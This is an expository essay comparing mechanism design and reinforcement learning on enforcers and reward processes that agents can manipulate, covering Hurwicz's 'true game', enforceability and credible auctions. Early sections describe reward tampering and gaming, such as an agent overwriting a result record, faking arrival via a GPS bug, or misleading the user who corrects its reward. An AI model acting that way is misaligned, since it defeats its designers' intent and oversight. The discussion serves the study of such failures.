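# Modelling the Auctioneer or the Reward Process as Something Agents Can Manipulate

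## What standard models assume about enforcers and rewards

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that produce good outcomes when people have private information and interests of their own. Auctions are its best-known application. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns from a numerical score, called reward, and tries to collect as much of it as possible. In both fields, something determines the consequences of a choice. In an auction, the auctioneer opens the bids, names a winner and collects payment. In reinforcement learning, the reward process, meaning everything that produces the agent's reward, turns what the agent has done into a number.

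Textbook models assume that this go-between works as intended. The auctioneer applies the announced rules, and the agent's actions cannot change how the reward process computes reward. But real auctioneers sometimes cheat, and a reward function is usually a program on a computer that a capable enough agent might gain access to. Economists and AI researchers have therefore built larger models, which add actions, players or variables that the textbook models treat as fixed. This section starts with the textbook models because the larger ones keep most of their parts.

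### Mechanisms, equilibrium and honest reports

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the Nobel prize for founding mechanism design, defines a mechanism in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), as a strategy set for each participant, listing what that participant may do, and an outcome function, which gives the result of each combination of choices. In an election, the ballots are the strategies and the person elected is the outcome. Voters' feelings about the winner are not part of the mechanism. Adding them as numerical payoffs turns the mechanism into a game. Hurwicz keeps payoffs separate because legislators can rewrite a mechanism directly, but a designer has to take people's preferences as they are.

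Economists often predict what people will do under a mechanism by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies (one per player) where no player gains by changing only their own. A mechanism is incentive compatible when reporting private information truthfully is an equilibrium.

Getting people to report their values truthfully is difficult. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) describes Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Each knows only what the piano is worth to them. Both name a price at the same moment, and if Peter's is higher they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, the piano would change hands whenever Peter valued it more. But Erika does better by asking for slightly more than her value, because she loses only sales that would have gained her almost nothing and gets a higher price in all the others. Peter has the same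 reason to bid low. Suppose the two values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1,000, and each person's price is a linear function of their value. In the best equilibrium, trade then happens only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 250, so Erika keeps a piano worth 500 to her and 700 to him. Changing the pricing rule cannot fully solve this problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, in situations of this kind, no mechanism that people join voluntarily can secure every worthwhile trade.

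The revelation principle explains why economists care so much about truthful reporting. It lets a researcher looking for the best mechanism restrict the search to incentive-compatible direct mechanisms, in which participants report their information to a "centre" that converts the reports into an outcome by a fixed rule and makes no choices of its own.

### The second-price auction, honestly run

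William Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the winner of a sealed-bid sale should pay the second-highest bid instead of the highest. If a painting is worth 100 to Ann and 60 to Ben, and each bids that amount, Ann wins, pays 60 and gains 40.

Ann could not have done better than bidding her true value of 100. Any bid above Ben's 60 would have won at the same price, because her own bid determines only whether she wins. A bid of 50 would have lost her the painting and the gain of 40. Bidding too high can also hurt her. If Ben had bid 120, a bid of 130 would have won Ann the painting at a loss of 20, while a truthful bid of 100 would have cost her nothing. The same reasoning holds whatever Ben bids, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. This is a stronger property than Nash equilibrium, because Ann doesn't need to predict Ben's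 bid.

Ann can't simply bid her full value in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. Winning at full value earns nothing, so each bidder bids less than their value, by an amount that depends on what the others are likely to do. Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, give the equilibrium for two risk-neutral bidders with values drawn evenly from 0 to 100: each bids half their value. Ann would then bid 50 and Ben 30. The seller gets 50 instead of 60 for this painting but averages the same over many sales, because the lower of two such values and half of the higher both average 33⅓. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020), traces the general result, the revenue-equivalence theorem, to Vickrey's work.

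On that account, the seller loses nothing on average by using a second-price auction, and the bidders don't need to be cunning. But Ann's reasoning assumes that the auctioneer will charge her 60. She sees her own bill but never sees Ben's bid, so if the auctioneer could bill her 99 instead, bidding honestly would cost her an extra 39.

Auction theorists usually assume that the auctioneer will follow the rules after seeing the bids, even when breaking them would be profitable. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call this assumption "full commitment". Dianat and Freer point out that it treats the bidders as strategic but not the seller. In the Academy's account, the auctioneer's task is to enforce the rules, which software can now do.

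Hurwicz made the same complaint about game theory at large. Some economists hold that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because nobody gains by leaving it. He replied that this assumes players consider only legal strategies and that some machinery, including information processing and payments as well as policing, makes the specified outcomes happen. If players also consider illegal moves, one of those may beat every legal one, so he wanted economists to study what he called the true game, which contains every feasible action. He also observed that economists had long paid far more attention to the information a mechanism requires than to whether anyone can carry the mechanism out.

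### Markov decision processes and the agent's reward

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions open to the agent in each state, and the probabilities of each possible next state and reward. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so earlier history matters only to the extent that the present state records it. The probability of moving to state *s′* and receiving reward *r* after taking action *a* in state *s* is written *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*).

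Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out, somebody must rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3.

Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one. A search begun on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and a search begun on a low battery runs it flat half the time. When the battery is low and one step is left, the robot should wait, which yields 1, against an expected −0.5 for searching. With three steps left on a low battery, it should recharge. Recharging earns nothing at once, but it lets the robot search from a high battery afterwards. The expected total is 3.5,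 against 3 if it waits first and 2.25 if it searches first. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises this expected sum of rewards over all the steps.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By that test, a robot's motors and sensors usually lie outside the agent, even though they are inside its casing. Modellers may draw the boundary in different places for different purposes, but the computation of reward is always outside the agent, because it defines the task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know exactly how its reward is computed, since the boundary marks the limit of its control, much as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. The agent constantly influences how much reward it receives by changing the state, but in this model it cannot change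 the rule that converts states into reward.

Standard reinforcement learning models place the reward outside the agent by stipulation. Sutton and Barto remark that rewards are presumably computed inside the bodies of animals and machines. Placing a robot's reward chip outside the agent in the model does not make the chip harder for the robot to reach. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) start from this gap in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended reward function, which expresses what the designers want, from the implemented reward function, which actually runs. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. As long as that formula is unchanged, the agent has to do the intended task to score well.

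### How far the two assumptions match

| | Auction | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The bidder | The agent |
| From what | A strategy set: the bids the rules allow | An action set: the moves open in each state |
| What delivers the consequences | The auctioneer, applying the outcome function | The reward process, running the reward function |
| Standard assumption | The auctioneer follows the announced rules | The agent's actions cannot change the reward function |

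The last row is the reason for comparing the fields, but the match is loose. An auctioneer has her own interests and usually earns more when the price is higher, so the concern in an auction is that the enforcer will deceive the bidders. A reward function has no interests, so the concern in reinforcement learning is that someone else will alter it, most obviously the participating agent. A designer can pay an auctioneer to be honest or fine her for lying. These incentives don't work on a reward function, but a designer can rebuild the agent that might interfere with it.

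A bidder who suspects a rigged sale can stay away or bid less, as Dianat and Freer point out, and a seller with a bad reputation suffers as a result, while the agent in a Markov decision process must pick an action at every step. The reward process is also seldom just a program, since it often includes a user who corrects the reward function from time to time. The agent can avoid or mislead that user, who in this respect is more like a human enforcer than code is.

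### Tampering with a reward and gaming one

An agent can collect reward that its designers never meant to give without interfering with the reward process. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture them even while losing the game. Such a program games its reward. The reward function runs as written, but its designers wrote it badly. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. A chess program rewarded only for winning would be tampering if it overwrote the record of the result, even though its reward was well designed.

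Auctions have a similar division between flaws in the mechanism and failures to carry it out. When Erika overstates what her piano is worth, she breaks no rule, and the lost sales result from a flaw in the mechanism. An auctioneer who charges Ann 99 fails to carry out a sound mechanism.

The boundary between gaming and tampering is less clear than these cases suggest. Everitt and colleagues set gaming aside as a separate problem, yet they count feeding the reward function false information as tampering and acknowledge that it is also a variety of gaming. In one of their examples, a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The code that assigns the reward is intact, but its input no longer reflects the car's location. An observer also cannot identify tampering with the reward function from an ordinary Markov decision process alone. Someone has to specify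 which part of the environment counts as the implemented reward function, and under what conditions the designers expected it to match their intentions. Everitt and colleagues specify both using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what can affect what.

Even if a defence stops an agent from tampering with its reward process, the agent may still pursue a badly chosen reward.

### Four views of what a larger model achieves

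Researchers have proposed three ways to deal with an auctioneer or reward process that can be manipulated. Economists who make the enforcer a player look for rules under which the enforcer does at least as well by being honest as by cheating. Everitt and colleagues would change what the agent optimises, so that altering the reward process no longer serves its objective. Cryptographers and hardware designers would replace the trusted person with a device that computes the outcome and lets others check it. One objection to all three is that every model, however large, leaves out some action that a real participant could take. Much of the disagreement is about whether a chain of enforcers can end without one whom everybody simply trusts, and whether real people and AI agents behave as the models predict.

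## Rule-breaking as a move in a larger game

The idea that good rules can make honesty in even an enforcer's interest rests on a way of modelling rule-breaking that Hurwicz developed late in his career. He circulated it as a University of Minnesota working paper in 1998 and revised that paper into his 2007 Nobel lecture. He also spent the last twenty years of his life trying to build a formal model of institutions in general, which he left unfinished, according to *Part front matter for Part II Mechanisms and Institutions* (2022), an introduction to a collection of his essays. Other economists have since filled in some of the definitions and disputed others.

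### Why an equilibrium does not enforce itself

Hurwicz rejected the claim that Nash equilibria enforce themselves because it is based only on legal strategies. Defenders of the claim point out that non-cooperative game theory rules out collusion, but a single player may still gain by switching to an illegal strategy.

In the second-price auction, for instance, Ann's truthful bid is her best choice only among the bids she could make. If she could take the painting without paying, she would gain 100 instead of 40, but comparing bids would not reveal this.

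Even if everyone sticks to legal strategies, people still have to bring about the outcome. Hurwicz's example is Social Security. A law can specify who receives payments and where the money comes from, but someone must then check each applicant's entitlement, work out the amount and collect the funds. He called all of this work "genuine implementation", and it requires money, information and legal authority. Enforcement is only one part of it. For example, paying subsidies to poor families so that they can keep their children healthy is implementation but not enforcement.

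Most economists use the word "implementation" more narrowly than Hurwicz did. *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) describes a literature in which researchers ask whether some set of rules exists whose Nash equilibrium outcomes match the outcomes they want. Showing that such rules exist does not settle who will run them or at what cost. For Hurwicz, implementation succeeds when the equilibrium outcomes of the game people actually play correspond to those the legislators had in mind.

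### The legal game inside the true game

Hurwicz models the game people actually play by starting with everything a person could do. He calls this set the true strategy domain and divides it into legal and illegal strategies. A true outcome function gives the consequences of each combination of choices, including illegal ones. The legal game is the part of the true game in which everyone uses only legal strategies.

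*Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) formalizes this, building on the 1998 paper. Each player *i* has a set *C*ᵢ of legal strategies and a larger set *D*ᵢ that also includes the illegal ones. The legal game *G* uses the sets *C*ᵢ, and the true game *H* uses the sets *D*ᵢ. Each player's payoff *U*ᵢ is the same in both games when everyone plays legal strategies, and *H* adds payoffs for when someone plays an illegal one.

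Myerson uses chess as an illustration. Either player could reach across the board and grab the other's king, but the damage to their reputation outside the game usually stops them. The rules of chess confine players to a set of moves and leave them free to choose within it, so Myerson rejects the idea that chess is an equilibrium of the larger game of life. An equilibrium specifies what each player does, so it would fix every move. A theory of enforcement therefore has to explain why people stay within a set of strategies, rather than why they pick a particular one.

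*H* is harder to write down than *G*. Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that the delegates who drafted the United States constitution could not fully describe what the players would be able to do or what would result. Much of the delegates' debate was about which outcomes a given set of rules would produce. In practice, the modeller includes only the illegal actions that seem to matter.

### A fine that works more than half the time

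Suppose a trader earns 3 by paying a sales tax and 5 by evading it. In the legal game the trader can only pay. In the true game the trader can also evade, and with probability *p* an inspector proves the evasion and the trader pays a fine of 4. Evading then earns 5 − 4*p* on average, so paying the tax is better when 3 > 5 − 4*p*, or *p* > 1/2.

If the inspector proves three evasions in four, evading is worth 2 and the trader pays. If the inspector proves only one in four, evading is worth 4 and the trader evades. The size of the fine also matters. A fine of 10 would deter evasion at any *p* above 1/5, while a fine below 2 would never deter it, because even a certain fine would be less than the 2 the trader gains by evading. These results assume that the trader cares only about average earnings; a trader who dislikes risk would obey at a somewhat lower *p*.

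Hurwicz's strong and weak standards of successful enforcement correspond to *p* above 1/2 and *p* equal to 1/2. Under the strong standard, some legal strategy dominates every illegal one, leaving the player better off whatever the others do. Under the weak standard, the player need only be no worse off by obeying the law. At exactly 1/2 the trader earns 3 either way, so the tax office would be relying on traders to obey without a reason to prefer it.

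### When obeying depends on what others do

Hurwicz suspected that strong enforcement was too much to ask, because a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying when everyone else is breaking the law. He called for a weaker concept but did not spell one out. Myerson did. In his definition, *G* is enforceable in *H* if the following holds for every player *i*, every combination *c*₋ᵢ of legal strategies by the other players, and every illegal strategy *d*ᵢ: there is a legal strategy *c*ᵢ such that

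*U*ᵢ(*c*₋ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) > *U*ᵢ(*c*₋ᵢ, *d*ᵢ).

This means that when all other players act legally, each illegal action a player could take is worse for them than some legal one. The condition is easier to satisfy than strong enforcement because it doesn't restrict what a player does once others have broken the rules, and because the legal action that beats a given illegal one may depend on what the others are doing.

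With a second trader, the change allows each trader's risk of a fine to depend on what the other does. Suppose the inspector has time to pursue only one case and proves a pursued case with probability 3/4. A lone evader is then fined with probability 3/4. If both traders evade, the inspector picks one at random, and each is fined with probability only 3/8. One trader's average earnings are as follows.

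| | The other trader pays | The other trader evades |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the tax | 3 | 3 |
| Evades the tax | 2 | 3.5 |

The tax law is enforceable in Myerson's sense, because a trader who expects the other to pay does better by paying. But a trader who expects the other to evade does better by evading, so the law is not strongly enforced. Both traders evading is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and each earns more in it than when both obey.

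Trockel and Haake (2017), in *Thoughts on Social Design*, object to Myerson's definition on this ground. They argue that a mechanism is meant to restrict what people do by attaching unattractive payoffs to other actions, and that a standard that tolerates rule-breaking whenever others also break the rules gives up that purpose. Such a standard fails when the players coordinate on an illegal equilibrium that suits them better. In their view, people will have confidence in a mechanism only if everybody trusts that each individual who deviates will face punishment. This condition is close to strong enforcement. In the example, meeting it would take a second inspector, so that an evader faced a 3/4 probability of punishment whatever the other trader did.

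In the example, "everyone evades" passes Myerson's test just as well as "everyone pays", since a trader who expects evasion does worse by paying. Myerson thinks a good model of institutions should have several solutions like this, because real institutions depend on cultural norms and on shared ideas about who has legitimate authority, and those could make no difference if the true game had only one solution. He illustrates this with a constitution written on parchment in a museum. Anybody could write different rules on a bigger parchment and start acting on them. People don't, because they expect others to treat this as treason, and which document it is treason to defy depends on what people already agree on. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it.

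The two sides want different things from a definition. Myerson's condition identifies rules that can last once people expect each other to follow them, but it doesn't ensure that people will come to expect this. The condition may be enough for a constitution that a country has long accepted. It doesn't capture the problem of a tax office that faces widespread evasion, and here Trockel and Haake seem to be right.

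They also find a technical gap. Myerson presents his condition as equivalent to the legal strategies forming a "curb set" (short for closed under rational behaviour), a concept from Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull. But Basu and Weibull allow for players who are unsure what the others will do, while Myerson's formula compares payoffs only against known choices. For example, suppose a supplier may legally deliver to the north gate or the south gate, and earns 10 if the buyer is waiting there and 0 otherwise. Dumping the goods on the public road between the gates is illegal but earns 6 in either case. Myerson's condition holds because, whichever gate the buyer has chosen, delivering there earns more than dumping. But a supplier who thinks the two gates equally likely expects 5 from either legal delivery and 6 from dumping, and will break the rule even though everyone else is obeying it.

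### Legality that depends on other people's actions

Trockel and Haake also object that Hurwicz's and Myerson's definitions depend entirely on the mechanism and leave out the preferences that reflect a society's values, customs and norms. As stated, this is hard to accept, because the payoffs *U*ᵢ already combine each outcome with how the player feels about it. A trader who was ashamed of evading would have a lower payoff from evading. Both definitions do fix in advance which actions count as legal, and Trockel and Haake's alternative changes that.

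Trockel and Haake borrow the framework of a "social system" from Gérard Debreu, who defined it in 1952 as a set of players, their possible actions, their payoffs and, for each player *i*, a rule βᵢ that lists the actions open to *i* given what all the others are doing. Trockel and Haake interpret that list as the actions that the others, through their own behaviour, jointly declare legal. A combination of actions is legal if each player's action is on the list that the other players' actions produce.

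Their example is a committee that has to take an ethically difficult decision and can do so only if at least half its members attend. In a committee of four, a member may stay away if two of the others attend, but must attend if only one of them does. Whether staying away is legal therefore depends on what the others do, so no list of permitted actions drawn up separately for each member would capture the rule exactly. Requiring two named members always to attend would guarantee a legal meeting, but it would forbid many acceptable combinations.

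This describes many real rules better than a fixed division into legal and illegal strategies does, but it doesn't answer the objection that Trockel and Haake raised against Myerson. They acknowledge that legality in Debreu's sense has nothing to do with rationality. For example, all four committee members might prefer to stay at home, and the rule βᵢ gives them no reason to come. Trockel and Haake leave the question of how legal combinations relate to curb sets to later work.

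### The inspector inside the model

In the example of the fine, *p* depends on what the inspector does. Suppose the inspector finds proof in 80% of cases. If the inspector reports every one of them, *p* is 0.8, evading is worth 1.8 and the trader pays the tax. If the inspector reports only half, *p* falls to 0.4, evading is worth 3.4 and the trader evades. With the fine at 4, the law works only if the inspector reports more than 62.5% of the evasions found.

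Nothing in the model so far gives the inspector a reason to work honestly. If the inspector becomes a player with strategies of their own, Myerson's condition applies to them as well. It requires that the inspector do better by working honestly than by staying idle when all the traders are paying their taxes. This is surprisingly hard to satisfy, because there is then no evasion to report. An inspector on a flat wage who finds the work at all tiring does better by staying at home, so the tax law is not enforceable in the larger game even though it was enforceable in the smaller one. A bonus for each proven evasion would not help, since there would be none to prove. The inspector's pay would have to depend on whether the inspections took place, and someone else would have to check that. An inspector might also take bribes, which led Hurwicz to ask who guards the guardians.

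Carmona's *On the Notion of Social Institutions* (2002), a chapter of a doctoral thesis that Hurwicz helped to examine, includes the enforcer in the game from the start. Outcomes follow from actions only by the laws of physics, so a fine is something that a person does. A legal code is the set of all strategies in which the prescribed punishment follows every illegal act. Because the punishers' behaviour is part of the code, a researcher has to check their incentives along with everyone else's. Hurwicz thought this approach suited institutions that emerge from people's repeated dealings with each other, but he did not accept that it could absorb mechanism design, which treats institutions as coming from outside the game.

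Carmona gives the example of an island with two farmers and a guardian. Good weather alternates between north and south, so each farmer has three loaves of bread in one period and none in the next. The guardian grows nothing but is strong enough to impose any division of the bread. Each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the loaves eaten, which averages about 0.87 per period if they don't share and 1 if all three people eat one loaf in every period. The farmers therefore gain from sharing, even though they have to feed the guardian who enforces it.

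The guardian accepts this because, by Carmona's assumption, he wants only one loaf. Carmona says the assumption is meant to make guarding the guardian easier. A guardian with the same tastes as the farmers could take all three loaves and raise his satisfaction in that period from 1 to about 1.73.

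## Auctions in which the auctioneer can cheat undetected

Carmona's guardian divides the bread honestly because he wants only one loaf. Most auctioneers, however, earn a commission that grows with the price, so they tend to want as much as they can get. Akbarpour and Li ask which auctions such an auctioneer would still run honestly. Theirs is the most developed version of the view that good rules can make honesty serve the enforcer's interests. It relies on bidders noticing some kinds of cheating but not others.

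### Cheating that bidders miss

An auctioneer in Connecticut who ran second-price auctions admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. The customer bid by mail and could not see anyone else's bids. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out bids that nobody has made, known as chandelier bids, to make demand look higher than it is.

Auctioneers can also cheat in online advertising, where companies called supply-side platforms auction the space on web pages, often within milliseconds. In 2017 the trade publication Digiday reported, in *How SSPs use deceptive price floors to squeeze ad buyers*, that some platforms waited for the bids to arrive before setting a minimum price. If one advertiser bids $10 and the next bids $4, a second-price auction should charge the winner $4, but a floor of $9 set after the bids arrive raises the price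 to $9. Mani Gandham, who ran the company Instinctive, told Digiday that buyers had "no way to tell", because pages and audiences differ too much for buyers to learn anything by comparing results across platforms. MediaPost reported, in *Who's On First, What's Going On With Second*, that the exchange OpenX had analysed more than a million advertising sales and found several platforms that appeared to be secretly charging winners their full bids. OpenX competed with those platforms, so it stood to gain from doubts about them.

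When Vickrey proposed the second-price auction, he thought it would need special arrangements to prevent the auctioneer from cheating, whereas he described the first-price auction as "automatically self-policing". Few sellers adopted his design. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, attributed this partly to fear of cheating and partly to bidders' reluctance to reveal their true values, which third parties could exploit. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, still listed false bids by the seller among the obstacles to Vickrey's approach.

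### What suspicion costs an honest seller

*On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Porter and Shoham, 2004) calculates how bidders should respond to a seller who might cheat. The seller looks at the sealed bids in a second-price auction and, with a probability *P* that all the bidders know, adds a fake bid just below the highest one. If there are *N* bidders, whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, each should bid the fraction (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *P*) of their value. They therefore bid their full value when *P* is 0, and make the usual first-price auction bid when *P* is 1, because the winner then always pays their own bid.

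Suppose *P* is 1/2 and the bidders are Ann and Ben, who value the item at 100 and 60. Each bids two-thirds of their value, so Ann bids about 67 and Ben bids 40. An honest seller collects 40 instead of the 60 that trusting bidders would have paid, while a dishonest one collects almost 67. Over many such sales, an honest seller loses a third of the revenue. The loss shrinks to 11% with five bidders and about 5% with ten, because bidders who face more competition have less room to bid low.

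Bidders don't lose on average, because they bid low enough to recover what they lose to cheats. If their values range from 0 to 100, an honest seller averages about 22 per sale and a dishonest one about 44. The mean of the two is 33⅓, which is what a trusted seller would earn. The dishonest sellers' gains therefore come out of the honest sellers' revenue.

An honest seller therefore has reason to avoid second-price auctions, as *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions* (Rothkopf and Harstad, 1995) had already shown. In one of its models, which Porter and Shoham summarise, the seller knows how likely he is to have both the opportunity and the will to cheat, while bidders know only how this likelihood varies among sellers. He then chooses between a first-price and a second-price auction. Only a seller with the highest possible likelihood of cheating chooses the second-price auction.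 The formula above implies that, in the two-bidder example, a second-price auction earns more than a first-price one only for a seller who cheats more often than bidders expect. More honest sellers switch to first-price auctions, so the remaining sellers are less honest on average, and bidders lower their bids again.

Reputation might protect an honest seller who holds many auctions. In Rothkopf and Harstad's other model, bidders trust the seller until they catch him cheating, then assume he always cheats. A seller who cheats whenever it is profitable eventually loses their trust. But the effect of reputation depends on how often bidders catch cheating, and some important sales, such as spectrum licence auctions, are too rare for it to matter much. Advertising auctions happen often enough for buyers to search the records for suspicious patterns, although Gandham's remark suggests this is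 hard.

Vickrey proposed handing the sale to a third party with no stake in the price. Akbarpour and Li reply that such a person would have little reason to work hard, like an inspector on a flat wage. Auction houses are therefore usually paid by commission. As of 2020, eBay charged 10% of the price in most categories, up to $750, so it had a direct interest in raising prices only up to $7,500.

### Making the auctioneer a player

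Rothkopf and Harstad studied particular kinds of cheating in particular auctions, as did Porter and Shoham. Akbarpour and Li instead modelled the auctioneer as a player in a larger game, as Hurwicz wanted, and looked for auctions in which she gains nothing from any lie that would go unnoticed.

The auctioneer first announces a protocol, which consists of the auction's rules and the strategies the bidders are to follow. She then telephones the bidders privately, one at a time. On each call she gives the bidder a message, such as the current price, and a set of permitted replies, and the bidder chooses one. The rules specify whom she should call, in what order and with what messages, and which outcome she should then choose. She could break them by calling people in a different order, giving them false information or choosing a different outcome.

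Each bidder knows what was said on their own calls, whether they won and how much they paid, but not what other bidders said or paid. Such an observation has an innocent explanation if an honest auctioneer would have produced it for some possible values of the other bidders. A safe deviation is a departure from the rules that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation, whatever the bidders' true values are. A protocol is credible if the auctioneer expects to do at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

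Different people's innocent explanations may contradict each other. Suppose a seller asks 50 for a table through a middleman entitled to a 10% commission. The middleman tells the buyer that the price is 60, and the buyer accepts. The seller receives the 45 he expects, and the middleman keeps 15 instead of 5. The buyer believes that the seller asked for 60, and the seller believes that the buyer paid 50, so neither can discover the lie alone.

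Akbarpour and Li take this idea from Hurwicz, who in 1972 described cheating as behaviour that a participant can make look legal by misrepresenting their own preferences. A seller who overstates what her piano is worth acts just like an honest seller with a more valuable piano. The auctioneer does something similar when she misrepresents other bidders' preferences to a bidder.

The model leaves out any cheating that a bidder would detect, assuming that something outside the auction, such as the law, deters it. Later critics have questioned its assumptions about what bidders can observe. Under these assumptions, a credible auction needs no one to watch the auctioneer.

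The auctioneer can cheat undetected only because bidders communicate with it privately. If all the bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the auctioneer could not misreport them. But bidders often want secrecy. A mobile phone company, for example, may not want its rivals to learn how much it would pay for a band of spectrum. Sellers who fear collusion may also forbid bidders to confer. Even if nine out of ten bidders in a second-price auction compare bids afterwards, the auctioneer can still cheat by attributing a fake bid to the tenth.

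### Why one sealed-bid auction fails and the other holds

Suppose Ann bids 100 for the painting and Ben bids 60 in a second-price auction. The rules say Ann should pay 60, but the auctioneer can charge her any price up to 100. If the price is 90, Ann can't tell that the auctioneer cheated, because Ben might have bid 90. Ben knows only that he lost, which he would expect if Ann had bid more than 60. The auctioneer can therefore gain up to 40 without either of them noticing, so the second-price auction is not credible. The auctioneer can't safely charge Ann 110, because the rules never make a winner pay more than their bid.

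In a first-price auction for a painting, Ann bids 50 and Ben bids 30. If Ann wins, she expects to pay 50 whatever Ben bid, so any other price would expose the auctioneer. The auctioneer could tell Ann that she lost and sell the painting to Ben for 30, or keep it and earn nothing. The auctioneer therefore earns the most by selling to Ann for 50, as the rules require.

Akbarpour and Li show that in every credible sealed-bid auction, the winner's price must depend on the winner's bid alone. Suppose instead that a winner who bid 50 would pay 35 if the other bids were low and 45 if they were high. The auctioneer could always charge 45, and the winner would assume that the other bids had been high.

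In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid. The auctioneer collects the same amount whether or not she hands over the prize. If the prize is worth anything to her, she does better by keeping it and telling every bidder that somebody else won, so the auction is not credible.

### Why the ascending auction holds

In an ascending auction, the price starts at a reserve, the lowest price the seller will accept, and rises in small steps. At each step a bidder must either accept the new price or quit for good. The last bidder wins and pays the price they last accepted. A bidder's best strategy, whatever the others do, is to stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to them.

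In an ascending auction held by telephone, the auctioneer can tell Ann that Ben is still bidding after he has quit. Akbarpour and Li show that the auctioneer has no incentive to do this if the reserve price is set correctly.

Suppose that each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the reserve is 1/2. Ben quits at 0.6 and Ann is still in. An honest auctioneer stops there and collects 0.6. A dishonest one could pretend that Ben is still bidding and raise the price to 0.7, but she knows only that Ann's value lies between 0.6 and 1, so the probability that Ann will accept 0.7 is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If Ann quits, the painting goes unsold, because a bidder who has quit would know that something was wrong if the auctioneer then sold it to them. The dishonest auctioneer can therefore expect only 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, and raising the price further would lower her expected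 revenue even more.

| Price the auctioneer pushes to | Probability that Ann accepts | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (stops honestly) | 100% | 0.600 |
| 0.65 | 87.5% | 0.569 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 0.525 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.400 |
| 0.90 | 25% | 0.225 |

At any price *p* above 0.6, the expected revenue is *p*(1 − *p*)/0.4. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 1/2 and falls after that, so raising the price further always lowers the auctioneer's expected revenue. If Ben quits at a different price above 1/2, the denominator changes but the peak stays at 1/2.

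The auctioneer stays honest because she does not know Ann's value. If she knew it was 0.9, she could push the price to nearly 0.9 without risk. Ann would reveal her value in a truthful sealed bid, but in the ascending auction she reveals only that she would pay more than the price at which Ben quit.

A low reserve also gives the auctioneer a reason to invent bids. Suppose the reserve were 0.3 and Ben quit as soon as the bidding began. Stopping would earn 0.30, while pretending that Ben was still bidding until the price reached 0.5 would earn 0.5 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.357, on average. An owner who sets a low reserve to give buyers a bargain therefore can't rely on an auctioneer paid on commission to respect it. As Akbarpour and Li put it, the ascending auction is credible because it is optimal, meaning that it raises as much revenue on average as any auction that bidders would willingly join.

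The general proof uses the fact that a bidder in an ascending auction never pays more than a price they have accepted, so staying in until the price reaches their value remains the best strategy even if the auctioneer makes safe deviations. If one of those deviations raised her revenue, she could have announced it as the official rule, and bidders would have behaved the same way. The new auction would then earn more than the original, which is impossible because the original already earns the maximum. The argument does not work for the second-price auction because Ann would not bid 100 if the rules openly allowed the auctioneer to charge her that much.

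### The trilemma and its conditions

Akbarpour and Li call an auction static if each bidder acts once, without learning what the others have done, and strategy-proof if each bidder has a dominant strategy. Their trilemma is that an optimal auction can be any two of static, strategy-proof and credible, but not all three. For each pair of properties, one familiar format is the optimal auction that has both.

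| | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price auction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending auction | No | Yes | Yes |

In each case the auction needs the right reserve. The ascending auction's place in the table also depends on some technical conditions, such as the auctioneer making any final take-it-or-leave-it offer in a single step. A Dutch auction is credible but has neither of the other properties. The price falls until somebody claims the object, and the auctioneer must then sell at that price. But bidders act more than once, and the best time to claim depends on what the others will do.

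The trilemma applies only to optimal auctions. A seller who accepts less revenue can have all three properties. For example, she could privately offer Ann and Ben the painting at a fixed price and give Ann priority if both say yes. Each answers once, each should say yes if the painting is worth more to them than the price, and the seller can't charge anyone more. If values are again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is about 0.58 and earns 0.385 on average, about 8% less than the 0.417 from the best auction.

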